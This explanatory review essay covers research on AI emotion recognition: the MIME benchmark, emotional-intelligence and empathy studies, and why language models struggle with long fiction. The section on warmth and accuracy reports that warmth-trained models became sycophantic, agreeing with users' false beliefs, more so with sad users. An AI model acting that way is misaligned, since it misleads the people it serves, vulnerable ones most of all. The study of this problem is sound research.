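In *Face Is Not All You Need*, Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026) present MIME, a test of emotion recognition for situations where cameras fail, callers cover their faces or microphones cut out. It has 2,000 clips from social media and four existing collections, including DFEW, split roughly equally among seven emotion categories. Some clips are complete. Others are missing the details of the face, its whole structure, the sound or the entire picture.

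All seven models scored below 50% on F1. Gemini 3.1 Flash reached 46.6%, Doubao Seed 2.0 45.3%, Qwen3.5-plus 42.6%, Qwen3.5-27B 41.0%, GPT-5-mini 33.5%, GPT-5-nano 27.0% and GPT-5.4-nano 26.2%. Several of these are small, cheap versions, and the test did not include the full GPT-5 or a Gemini Pro model, so the scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

The results for individual conditions are odd. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models:

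| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Doubao Seed 2.0 | Qwen3.5-plus | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available | 46% | 51% | 48% | 27% |
| No sound | 51% | 47% | 46% | 32% |
| Face details lost | 51% | 49% | 45% | 25% |
| Face details lost, no sound | 38% | 41% | 36% | 23% |
| Face structure lost | 49% | 48% | 40% | 37% |
| Face structure lost, no sound | 48% | 48% | 50% | 44% |
| No picture | 44% | 42% | 43% | 50% |

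Jia and colleagues' evidence that sound compensates for an unclear face is inconsistent. They base this conclusion on Gemini, whose accuracy fell from 51% to 38% when sound was removed from clips of faces without details. But when the faces had lost their structure, removing the sound hardly affected Gemini and raised Qwen3.5-plus's accuracy by ten points. All seven models also did better on silent clips with severely damaged faces than on silent clips with mildly damaged ones. The most likely explanation is that each condition used different clips, some harder than others. A better test would use the same clips in every condition and remove one signal at a time.

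It is harder to explain in this way why GPT-5-mini was right on 50% of the clips without a picture but only 27% of the complete ones. OpenAI's two nano models showed the same pattern. The clips without a picture were not easier for the other four models, which scored between 42% and 44% on them. So OpenAI's small models probably made poor use of the pictures, much as GPT-5 did when it labeled almost every photographed face "neutral".

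Some models also overused "neutral" on MIME. Gemini 3.1 Flash recognized 68% of the neutral clips, but its F1 for that category was only 0.41, which implies that just 29% of its "neutral" answers were correct. Disgust was the hardest emotion for all seven models except GPT-5.4-nano, which did slightly worse on surprise. F1 scores for disgust ranged from 0.09 to 0.32.

MIME also allows a rough check on the positivity bias. Gemini 3.1 Flash recognized 51% of the happy clips and an average of 42% across sadness, anger, disgust and fear. Doubao and the two Qwen models had larger gaps in the same direction. OpenAI's three small models showed the reverse pattern. GPT-5-mini, for example, recognized 21% of the happy clips and 37% of the negative ones. So the bias that Piterman and colleagues found in Gemini also appears in some other companies' models, but not in all multimodal models.

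Jia and colleagues also asked the seven models to describe the face, body, scene and sound before naming an emotion. One of the models, Qwen3.5-plus, then scored the descriptions and the reasoning out of 10. All seven scored higher for describing what was there than for inferring an emotion from it. Qwen3.5-plus, for example, received 6.7 for description and 5.3 for inference. This agrees with the older finding that detecting a smile is easier than knowing what it means. The scores may be biased, because Qwen3.5-plus was judging its own answers along with the others and gave itself the highest marks on both counts. Three experts checked 173 items and agreed closely with its scores, so a large bias is unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

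The researchers also report that models with better reasoning were more accurate. This link is partly built into their overall index, because 30% of the index depends on whether the final label is correct.

### General and specialised models

An emotion recognition system can be a small classifier trained for the purpose, a general model used as it is, or a general model trained further on emotional material. Wu and colleagues used scores from other publications to compare these options for sounds, faces, emotional images and conversations.

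Proprietary general models, such as those from OpenAI and Google, consistently did worse than small specialised models on older datasets, but on newer tests designed for language models they kept up even with models trained specifically on emotion. The survey suggests that the specialised models did better on older datasets partly because they had learned the annotators' categories and habits, such as how IEMOCAP's annotators distinguished anger from frustration.

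The newer tests don't settle which approach is better. Many of them require free text or answers to varied questions, which a classifier with seven fixed outputs can't produce, so they compared the general models with other language models. Some also use a language model to score the answers. A small specialised system is probably hard to beat on a fixed task with plenty of labeled examples, while general models are probably more useful when the questions vary. The comparison includes reports on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Newer models may have narrowed the gap on the older datasets.

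In their earlier survey, Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why general models fall short on emotion. First, emotional labels are expensive because several people must judge each item, and datasets are hard to combine because they often use incompatible sets of emotions. Second, each signal carries information that the others lack and sometimes contradict.

Further training addresses the shortage of labels most directly. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model a clip with the desired answer and adjust the model to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program rewards the good ones, and the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers. Developers often combine the two. R1-Omni, which recognizes emotion in video with sound, was first fine-tuned on 580 clips with written explanations and then trained with reinforcement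 learning on 15,306 clips that had only emotion labels. Reinforcement learning needs fewer written explanations, which are costly to produce, but it takes much more computing power because it involves generating and testing many answers.

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can both help. According to Wu and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning came close to or outperformed small specialised models on several older datasets and proprietary models on newer tests. Supervised fine-tuning was less dependable, and some fine-tuned models did worse than untuned open models on two of the newer tests, MVEI and EmoBench-M. A model can evidently get better at producing one dataset's labels without getting better at interpreting emotion. Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. Wu and colleagues caution that the models they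 compared also differ in size and design, so they can't attribute the differences in performance to training alone.

Rewards can also target particular faults. A model may label a clip correctly but cite evidence that isn't there, such as a trembling voice in a clip without sound. One method in the survey, OPPO, hides a signal during training and discourages the model from making claims that depend on it. Another, AVEm-DPO, uses pairs of accurate and invented descriptions to train models to prefer the accurate ones. These methods make explanations more faithful to the recording, though not necessarily to how the model reached its answer.

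PersSER, another method that Wu and colleagues describe, gives the model sample recordings of the speaker whose emotion it has to recognize, because training on thousands of other people does not show how that speaker normally sounds. This could help with a caller who always speaks loudly and fast, or with someone whose voice has become quiet and flat because of Parkinson's disease.

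## Emotion in written language and replies that seem empathic

Piterman and colleagues note that language models do best, relative to people, on written language, and report weaker results on gestures. The models beat the average person on tests of emotional knowledge, and raters often find the models' replies more empathic than doctors' replies. These results are the best evidence against the general claim that machines fail at emotion.

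Suppose a customer calls about a refund that is three weeks late. A model might correctly predict that people are usually annoyed in this situation. It might detect that this customer is frightened instead, because she needs the money for rent. Or it might write a reply that makes her feel understood. Emotional-intelligence tests measure the general knowledge, and empathy ratings measure the effect of the reply. Neither directly measures whether the model detected her fear, yet a company promises that ability when it says its software senses how customers feel.

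### Emotional-intelligence tests

These tests describe a situation and offer a fixed set of answers. An invented item might read:

> Marta's refund is three weeks late. An employee has twice promised to send it the next day and twice failed to. Marta is most likely to feel (a) guilty, (b) angry, (c) relieved, (d) proud or (e) bored.

"Angry" earns one point and the other answers earn none. The score is the share of points earned. In one such test, the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), the correct answers come from appraisal theory, which ties each emotion to a judgement about an event. Marta would be angry because she judges that someone else is keeping her from what she is owed.

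Other tests cover how to handle an emotion. Marta might have to pick two of four thoughts. Planning her next call and accepting that refunds take time would earn half a point each, while blaming herself or expecting never to see the money would earn nothing. Random picks average 50%, because each has an even chance of earning half a point.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

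| Test | Task | Guessing | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Name the likely emotion | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name two emotions that mix or follow each other | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose helpful thoughts about one's own situation | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose a response to someone else's emotion | 20% | 45% | 75% |

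ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek V3 had the highest averages, at 84%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, at 76%. The study does not cover later models.

The human scores may be a little low because most came from university students. Adults whom Schlegel and colleagues recruited online for another part of the study averaged 62% on the same tests, two of which were shortened. The models' lead over these adults is smaller, but most of it remains.

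Memorized answers probably don't explain the lead either. The full item lists of the first three tests in the table are available online, while copyright protects the items of GECo Regulation. If the models had mainly remembered answers, their lead should have been smaller on GECo Regulation, but it was 30 percentage points, compared with 18 to 26 on the three public tests.

A bigger problem is how the test defines a correct answer. The correct answers in GECo Management come from a theory of conflict management, which specifies when to give way, compromise, compete, collaborate or avoid the issue. A person who scores 45% may be bad at handling upset colleagues, or may just disagree with the theory. A language model has probably been trained on a great deal of psychology, so it may pick the answer psychologists favour. That reflects real knowledge, which is useful to someone who wants advice,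 but the knowledge is about people in general.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, including the correct answers. Raters found 88% of its 105 scenarios not highly similar to any original scenario, so the model had not simply paraphrased. Across five studies, 467 people took an original test and its new counterpart. They averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on ChatGPT-4's versions, so the researchers judged the two equally difficult.

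However, that average combines large differences in opposite directions. People scored 69% on the original STEM and 93% on the new one, whose answers were evidently too obvious. On GEMOK-Blends, they scored 68% on the original and 47% on the new version. Scores on the old and new versions correlated at 0.46, so the two measure something similar, but ChatGPT-4's tests would need piloting, as any first draft would.

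### The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale

The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale describes 20 scenes with two characters, and test-takers write how they and the other person would feel. They have to find their own emotion words, which a multiple-choice test would supply. *Levels of Emotional Awareness* explains that the scale's designers chose this approach to see how people spontaneously organize their experience.

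Scorers give more points for more complex descriptions of emotion. If the scene were the late refund, "I'd feel sick" would score low because it names only a bodily sensation, and "I'd want to shout" would score slightly higher because it names an urge. "I'd be angry" would score higher again for naming one distinct emotion, and "I'd be angry but also embarrassed about making a fuss" would score higher still for naming two. The highest level requires distinct blends of emotion for both characters. Each scene is worth up to five points, for a maximum of 100.

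In *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations*, Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues (2023) gave the scale to the free version of ChatGPT, which scored 85 in January 2023 and 98 in February. In a French sample of 750 people, men had averaged 56 and women 59. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports a score of 97 for both ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard. These models are long out of date, but later ones could hardly score much higher.

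The scale suits language models unusually well because it rewards a rich emotional vocabulary and its manual has no list of right and wrong answers. *Development and validation of a computer program for measuring emotional awareness* reports that when software scored the German version from the text alone, its scores correlated at 0.97 with those of human scorers. ChatGPT's published answers from February are also longer than those from January, which gave it room for more emotions and may account for some of the 13-point rise.

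ChatGPT did more than list emotions. Two psychologists gave its answers an average of 9.8 out of 10 for how well they fitted the scenes. It also earned 24 of 25 points on five scenes the researchers invented, so it can't have relied only on remembered material.

Because ChatGPT has no feelings of its own to report, the researchers changed the task to ask how "the human" in each scene would feel. The test therefore measured how well ChatGPT described the likely feelings of imaginary people. One of its February answers included the caveat that "these are just general assumptions" and that individuals' reactions vary.

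### Empathy ratings in health care

The largest body of evidence on empathic replies comes from medicine. The review *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, *British Medical Bulletin*, 2025) covers 15 studies that compared chatbots with health professionals on real patients' questions, complaints or conversations. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot received significantly higher empathy ratings than the professionals. The professionals were rated higher in the other two, both in dermatology.

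Thirteen studies had suitable data for a meta-analysis, all on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The standardized mean difference $d$, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 0.87 in the chatbots' favour. If ratings follow a bell curve, the probability that a randomly chosen chatbot reply gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.615) = 0.73$$

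where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With no difference between the two, $P$ would be 0.5.

In all 15 studies, people other than the recipient rated the replies. These raters included doctors, students, laypeople and patients standing in for the person who had asked. In 14 studies they did not know which replies came from a chatbot; this is not reported for the remaining study. They always judged written text, even in the one study where patients had spoken to the system. Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text-based chatbots are unlikely to do harm through a lack of empathy. That goes further than the evidence, because the patients concerned were never asked whether a reply had helped or hurt.

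The human replies were also not always good examples of medical care. The best-known study compared ChatGPT-3.5 with doctors who answer strangers' questions for free on Reddit. Other health professionals judged 45% of the chatbot's replies empathic, but only 5% of the doctors'. A volunteer's two-sentence reply, even a helpful one, will probably seem curt next to several polite paragraphs. In another study, ChatGPT outscored plastic surgeons and their colleagues overall, but its lead was not significant when it had to be brief. Only two of the 15 studies involved professionals answering their own patients with access to the patients' records.

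Measurement was weak too, because most studies used a single question, such as how empathic the reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. Only one used a validated questionnaire, and it found a difference of just 0.15 between ChatGPT-3.5 and neurologists, which corresponds to a $P$ of 0.54. That study used four patient emails, too few to overturn the other studies' findings. Still, the size of the chatbots' advantage depends on the setting, since estimates ranged from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of GPT-4.

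A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reports that language models generally did as well as physicians or better across eight studies of empathy. It includes some of the same studies as the earlier review, including the one on Reddit, so it is not independent confirmation.

Howcroft and colleagues point out that no study in their review tested GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, or compared a voice-enabled chatbot with health professionals. They suggest having clinicians write the medical content and a chatbot adjust the tone. This could combine the strengths of both, but patients would have to be told that an AI had helped, and knowing this affects how people read a reply.

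### When people know that an AI wrote the reply

Researchers can separate the effect of a message's wording from the effect of its label by showing people the same text labelled as written by a human or by AI. According to Hebrew University, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports nine such studies with more than 6,000 participants. People rated AI-generated messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. This advantage shrank if participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

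People usually rate a reply as slightly less empathic when it is labeled as AI-written. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as less empathic when the label named an AI than when it named a human author, with a $d$ of 0.27. They rated advice labeled as coming from a human and an AI together lower by practically the same amount. This counts against the proposal to have chatbots polish doctors' messages, although the label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

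Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, varied both the real author and the label. They used 50 pieces of relationship advice by people and 50 by GPT-4 (the January 2024 preview), choosing those that earlier readers had found most human. In their first experiment, 641 people each rated five texts from 1 to 5. Some of the averages were:

| Statement | Human text, labeled human | GPT-4 text, labeled AI | GPT-4 text, labeled human |
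|---|---|---|---|
| I would be satisfied with this advice | 3.64 | 3.91 | 4.13 |
| The author seems to detect the person's emotional state | 3.58 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| The author seems to experience similar emotions or situations | 3.46 | 3.23 | 3.34 |
| The author seems motivated to engage empathetically | 3.96 | 4.13 | 4.32 |

With honest labels, GPT-4's advice still scored higher on every measure except shared emotion. The label had no statistically significant effect in this experiment, but it may have been too easy to overlook, since the researchers had to exclude 288 of the original 931 participants who could not correctly recall their instructions. In a second experiment with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page and added an icon. The AI label now lowered satisfaction ($d$ = 0.26) and perceived shared emotion ($d$ = 0.21), while GPT-4's wording raised satisfaction by about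 twice as much ($d$ = 0.53).

These participants read advice meant for somebody else. In an experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), people described their own difficult situation and received a reply from a person or from Bing Chat, labeled correctly or incorrectly as human or AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the AI's replies generally made people feel more heard, but that people felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate. Accurate labels can therefore cancel the advantage of the AI's wording.

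In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose between human and AI replies that were always labelled truthfully. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in all but the third study, which reused AI replies from earlier research. Across the four studies, participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies as more empathic and felt more heard when they read them.

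The size of the AI's lead varied. In the second study, where undergraduate research assistants each wrote dozens of the human replies, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.83 points higher on a seven-point empathy scale. The lead was only 0.18 in the third study, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders or had been picked for their quality. Wenger and colleagues think the better human replies probably explain the smaller lead, but the AI replies in that study were different too. In the fourth study, participants described real events from their own lives and got a reply from GPT-4o or a stranger, and the lead was 0.26. Participants rated only replies from a source they had chosen, which may have favoured the AI if they chose it mainly for situations where they expected it to do well. None of the studies compared the AI with a friend.

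Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. They may have been judging how much effort a person would need to write such a text. Perceived effort was associated with feeling heard for both sources, and the association was stronger for humans in two of the three studies that tested this.

### What one person feels now

None of this shows that a model notices what a particular person feels. Suppose that 70% of people in Marta's position are angry and the rest are worried or don't care. A program that outputs "angry" for everyone will be right 70% of the time without using any information about Marta. What matters is how much of the remaining gap a system closes:

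$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{base rate}}{1 - \text{base rate}}$$

A system with 76% accuracy would have a gain of 0.20, and one with 70% would have none. Emotional-intelligence tests can't measure this gain, because their situations involve no real person and each has only one correct answer.

High empathy ratings are no better as evidence of emotion recognition. Festor and colleagues used texts from an earlier experiment in which writers, including GPT-4, had to advise a fictional friend facing a possible breakup. The writers were given the length of the relationship, whether the couple was gay or straight, and whether the problem was cheating or a move abroad. Readers still gave GPT-4 about 4 out of 5 for seeming to detect the friend's emotional state.

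In the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, participants imagined a situation, such as finding that their father had died in his sleep, wrote down three words for what they felt, and imagined receiving a reply. The AI never saw those words, because its replies had been generated in advance and the software picked one at random from a small pool for that situation. People still reported feeling comforted, cared for and validated. A reply can evidently have this effect by fitting the situation, even when the model has no information about the reader.

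*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”* makes the stronger philosophical claim that chatbots are not empathic at all and that high ratings can't show otherwise. It argues that recognition is more basic than empathy. Even readers who don't accept this and care only about a reply's effect should want to know whether the model would detect an unusual reaction, since a standard reply to grief may hurt someone who feels mostly relief.

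Models can use personal clues when the text contains them. If Marta writes that she had forgotten about the refund, a good model will probably not tell her how upset she must be. In the closest thing to a direct test, Li, Zhou and colleagues had people label their own social media posts. Language models matched the writers' labels somewhat better than other readers did, so they can pick up something about an individual, but they still missed a great deal. A better test would collect messages from many people in the same situation, along with their own reports of what they felt, and check whether a model does better than always naming the most common emotion.

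### Warmth and accuracy

A reply can make someone feel understood and still be wrong about the facts. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training for warmth makes such errors more common. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten responses: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o.

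The researchers compared each warm model with its original version on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on the medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew when users sounded vulnerable. It was 11.9 percentage points when users expressed sadness along with their question. Ibrahim and colleagues also added false beliefs to questions, for example by asking for the capital of France and suggesting London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. Agreeing with users regardless of the facts is called sycophancy, and people can easily mistake it for empathy.

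Training can damage a model for reasons unrelated to warmth, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which got worse at general knowledge. A developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

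The study covers only one way of training for warmth, and all five models date from 2024. Companies may use more elaborate methods that reward warmth and accuracy together. The researchers don't claim that the trade-off is unavoidable. They suggest training models on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but haven't tested this.

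## Why long fiction is hard for language models

A novel needs about 100,000 words that work together, far more than the few good sentences in a comforting reply. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Katherine Elkins (2026) argues that language models still struggle to write compelling long fiction, even though developers have trained them on thousands of novels. Elkins, a literary scholar at Kenyon College, has experimented with machine-written fiction since GPT-2. She calls this a paradox because training data usually shapes a model's output strongly.

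### The demand for books

Court records show how much developers wanted books. Meta trained its Llama models on pirated collections called Books3 and LibGen, although internal messages described the LibGen plan as a "medium-high legal risk". In one exchange, books were called "actually more important than web data". Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over nearly half a million works, and the settlement was still awaiting final approval in July 2026.

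These records are better evidence about books in general than about fiction. About two thirds of the titles in Books3 are nonfiction, which leaves roughly 60,000 works of fiction. Elkins acknowledges that the litigation does not show whether fiction improved the models. She guesses that novels contain unusually many examples of people misreading one another, changing their minds and acting on mixed motives.

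Developers may also want books for reasons unrelated to writing novels. Long, edited text could help a model summarise a contract or keep track of a long conversation. A model could therefore benefit a great deal from novels without learning to write one, which would make this less of a paradox than the title suggests.

### What a novel has to do

Elkins's more important claim is that good fiction makes three demands that current models meet poorly.

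She calls the first "narrative causation", meaning that an event should be surprising when it happens and seem inevitable afterwards. In her example, *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet dislikes Darcy until a letter from him overturns her opinion. The letter is a shock, but Austen has already planted signs that Wickham is evasive and Darcy is consistent, so the reversal makes sense in retrospect. The rule applies even to romance novels, whose readers know that the couple will end up together but not how two such incompatible people could get there.

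Later events should also change what earlier details mean, which Elkins calls informational revaluation. In a novel, for example, Nina's brother Tom might borrow her car and return it on page 12 with a full tank, which she thinks is considerate. When she learns on page 300 that the murderer drove 200 miles on the night Tom had the car, the full tank looks like evidence that Tom tried to hide a long journey.

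This works only if the book also contains details that never become evidence. Elkins mentions the barometer in Flaubert's "A Simple Heart", a detail the critic Roland Barthes made famous. It has no role in the plot and just makes the room seem real. A reader on page 12 shouldn't be able to tell whether the full tank is a clue or just a realistic detail like the barometer.

Finally, long fiction needs what Elkins calls multi-scale emotional architecture, in which the feeling in single words, sentences and scenes fits the movement of the whole book. In Nina's story, the scene with the car should be warm, or Tom's betrayal won't hurt. One slightly hurried sentence as he leaves might add a trace of unease. Later scenes should darken gradually, before Nina knows why. If they stay just as cheerful, the discovery may not move the reader, even though the plot is sound.

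### One token at a time

Because a language model chooses each token given everything before it, the probability of a whole novel with tokens $w_1$ to $w_T$ is a product:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Suppose a model writes Nina's story in one pass. It has to mention the full tank on page 12, before it has written page 300. If nothing in its internal state marks Tom as the murderer by then, it has no particular reason to mention petrol. If it makes Tom the murderer only on page 300, it can't go back and plant the clue, so the twist is surprising but doesn't feel inevitable. If it makes Tom suspicious early on, the most likely continuation is more suspicion, and readers will expect the twist.

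To reinterpret the full tank, the model also has to retrieve one unremarkable sentence from 100,000 words. As Elkins points out, nothing in the training objective guarantees that a decisive detail gets more of the model's attention than a merely prominent one. In most nonfiction, writers repeat important information or put it where readers will notice it, but a mystery writer tries to hide it.

Choosing the right emotional tone is hard for a similar reason. The right tone for page 12 depends on a scene the model hasn't written yet, while the text so far mostly indicates what tone would suit the current scene.

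A language model could still write a good novel in principle, because any probability distribution over complete novels, including the one that human novelists produce, exactly equals such a product. A perfect next-token predictor would mention the full tank as often as novelists with a murderous brother in mind do. Elkins therefore describes one-pass writing as a practical obstacle. The network would have to work out before page 12 a plot that a human author may have discovered only in the fifth draft.

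### Temperature and surprise

Developers can make a model's choices less predictable by raising a setting called temperature. The model divides each token's score $z_k$ by the temperature $T$ before applying the softmax function:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Elkins uses the sentence "The cat sat on the ___" to explain surprise. With invented scores and only three possible words, the probabilities might be:

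| Next word | Score | Probability at $T = 1$ | Probability at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 5 | 87.6% | 69.0% |
| chair | 3 | 11.9% | 25.4% |
| dragon | 0 | 0.6% | 5.7% |

Information theory measures how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the word's probability. At a temperature of 1, "mat" has a surprisal of 0.2 bits and "dragon" 7.4. Doubling the temperature makes "dragon" almost ten times as likely and raises the average surprisal from 0.58 to 1.11 bits.

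But a dragon is a good surprise only if the rest of the story gives it a reason to be there, and raising the temperature doesn't supply one. At a high temperature, Tom might return the car with a goose on the back seat that nothing else in the story explains. A high temperature also flattens the probabilities of words that should stay predictable, such as Tom's name or the colour of the car, so it can introduce contradictions along with novelty. Elkins thinks high temperatures probably contributed to the creativity of her early GPT-2 experiments, but even their output never stayed coherent at length.

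### How an emotional arc is computed

An emotional arc is the rise and fall of positive and negative feeling over a story. Elkins and her collaborator Jon Chun have computed arcs for hundreds of novels since 2018. Software gives each word or passage a sentiment score, from negative to positive, and then smooths the scores. A simple way to smooth them is a moving average, which replaces each score $s_t$ with the average of itself and its $k$ neighbours on either side:

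$$a_t = \frac{1}{2k+1} \sum_{i=-k}^{k} s_{t+i}$$

With $k = 1$ and invented scores for nine scenes of Nina's story, the result is:

| Scene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Average | – | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.30 | −0.40 | – |

The averages show a happy opening and then a long decline, without the brief relief in scene 7. With $k = 3$, only three points would remain (0.19, 0.04 and −0.14), nearly in a straight line. The number of peaks in an arc therefore depends partly on the smoothing.

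Elkins found clear arcs even in novels with little plot, such as Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse*, where the peaks and valleys belong to different characters. She concludes that emotional structure may be more fundamental than plot or character. The arcs can't establish this, because they measure the feeling expressed in the text, not what a reader feels. The scene in which Tom returns the car would get the same warm score on a second reading, even though the reader now knows what he has done. The method therefore misses the kind of revaluation that Elkins considers essential to fiction.

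Her evidence that models lack emotional architecture comes partly from comparisons that found less tension in machine-written stories than in human ones. In one comparison, performance improved by more than 40% when researchers built features such as story arcs and turning points into the generation process. Better instructions or design can therefore reduce the weakness, at least in part.

### How far ahead models plan

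Language models are trained to predict only the next token, but their internal activity can also represent words further ahead. Elkins cites research at Anthropic on how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, and *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the main example. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began that line. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed this representation, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the planned word had shaped the whole line.

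Maar and colleagues looked for similar planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, which creates a representation of a later word, from backward planning, which uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it. To test for both, they averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "sing" and at the end of lines that rhyme with "light". They then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model processed a new line. Before this change, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Afterward, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

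They also took second lines that the models had written, removed the last word, and had the model finish each line without seeing the first line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found more limited evidence of planning. They copied a model's internal state at a single position from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another, and checked whether the rhyme changed. Copying the state at the line break switched up to 63% of rhymes in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme changed only when they copied the state at the last word of the first line. Those two models apparently refer back to that word when they produce the rhyme,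 instead of storing a plan at the line break.

The two results are compatible. Maar and colleagues intervened at whichever position worked best, which was often that last word, and intervening there would change the rhyme under either mechanism. There is good evidence that models prepare for a rhyme, but it is less clear that they usually choose the word in advance.

Ma and Rui trained simple probes to predict later tokens in ordinary prose from a model's internal activity. The predictions worsened quickly with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they were no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. Eight tokens is about the length of a line of verse, and a novel has more than 100,000. However, the probes looked for exact words, so they could miss a vaguer plan, such as "the brother did it", that doesn't determine which word comes eight tokens later. None of these experiments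 shows whether a model can keep track of a plot for 300 pages, and Ma and Rui tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

### Outlines and revision

A model can write a novel in several passes. It can first write an outline in which Tom is the murderer, then use that outline to draft page 12. After page 300, it can reread the draft and add the full tank if it is missing. Elkins says the most successful approach she has found is iterative, with a person helping to plan, evaluate and revise.

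Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model to plan before it writes. They started with about 6,000 public-domain books and had other models summarise the scenes, then the chapters, and finally each whole book. They then reversed the order to train their 14-billion-parameter model to turn a request into a book plan, then chapter plans, and finally the original author's text.

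Zierstek and colleagues compared first chapters by their model with those by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 360 requests for new books, using seven criteria from narrative theory. Their model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. One criterion was whether important questions remained open at the end of the chapter. Their model met it 32.2% of the time, while the other two each met it less than 8% of the time. Writing one token at a time can't explain the difference, because all three models do so. The researchers suggest that chat assistants learn to answer questions and clear up uncertainty, which weakens a mystery.

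The authors chose the criteria and work for Pageshift Entertainment, which developed the model. A language model extracted information from each chapter, and fixed rules then determined whether the chapter passed, so the scores don't show whether people enjoyed reading the chapters. The comparison also can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of training on novels. Still, if a fairly small model can do better than GPT-5.5 at leaving a mystery open, difficulty with this is unlikely to be a basic limit of language models.

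Chapters followed their plans less closely as the book went on. Zierstek and colleagues rated from 1 to 7 how well each chapter followed its plan, and converted the ratings to percentages. The score fell from 73.1% in the first chapter to 65.4% in the second and 50.8% in the last one they evaluated, or from about 5.4 to 4.0 on the original scale. Part of the early drop occurred because the first chapter has its own planning stage, but the researchers consider the later scores too low for reliable book-length writing. An outline that names Tom as the murderer helps only if the model still follows it in chapter 30. A revision loop might catch departures from the plan, but this system writes each chapter only once.

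### Tests of reading whole novels

A system that revises its own novel has to be able to read it. Elkins cites three tests of whether models understand long books. The tests used models from 2023 to early 2025, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest.

NoCha is the most carefully designed of the three. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) had readers write 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024 so that models would not have seen them in training. Each pair has a true claim and a slightly altered version that is false. A model sees the whole book and one claim at a time, and gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing earns 25%.

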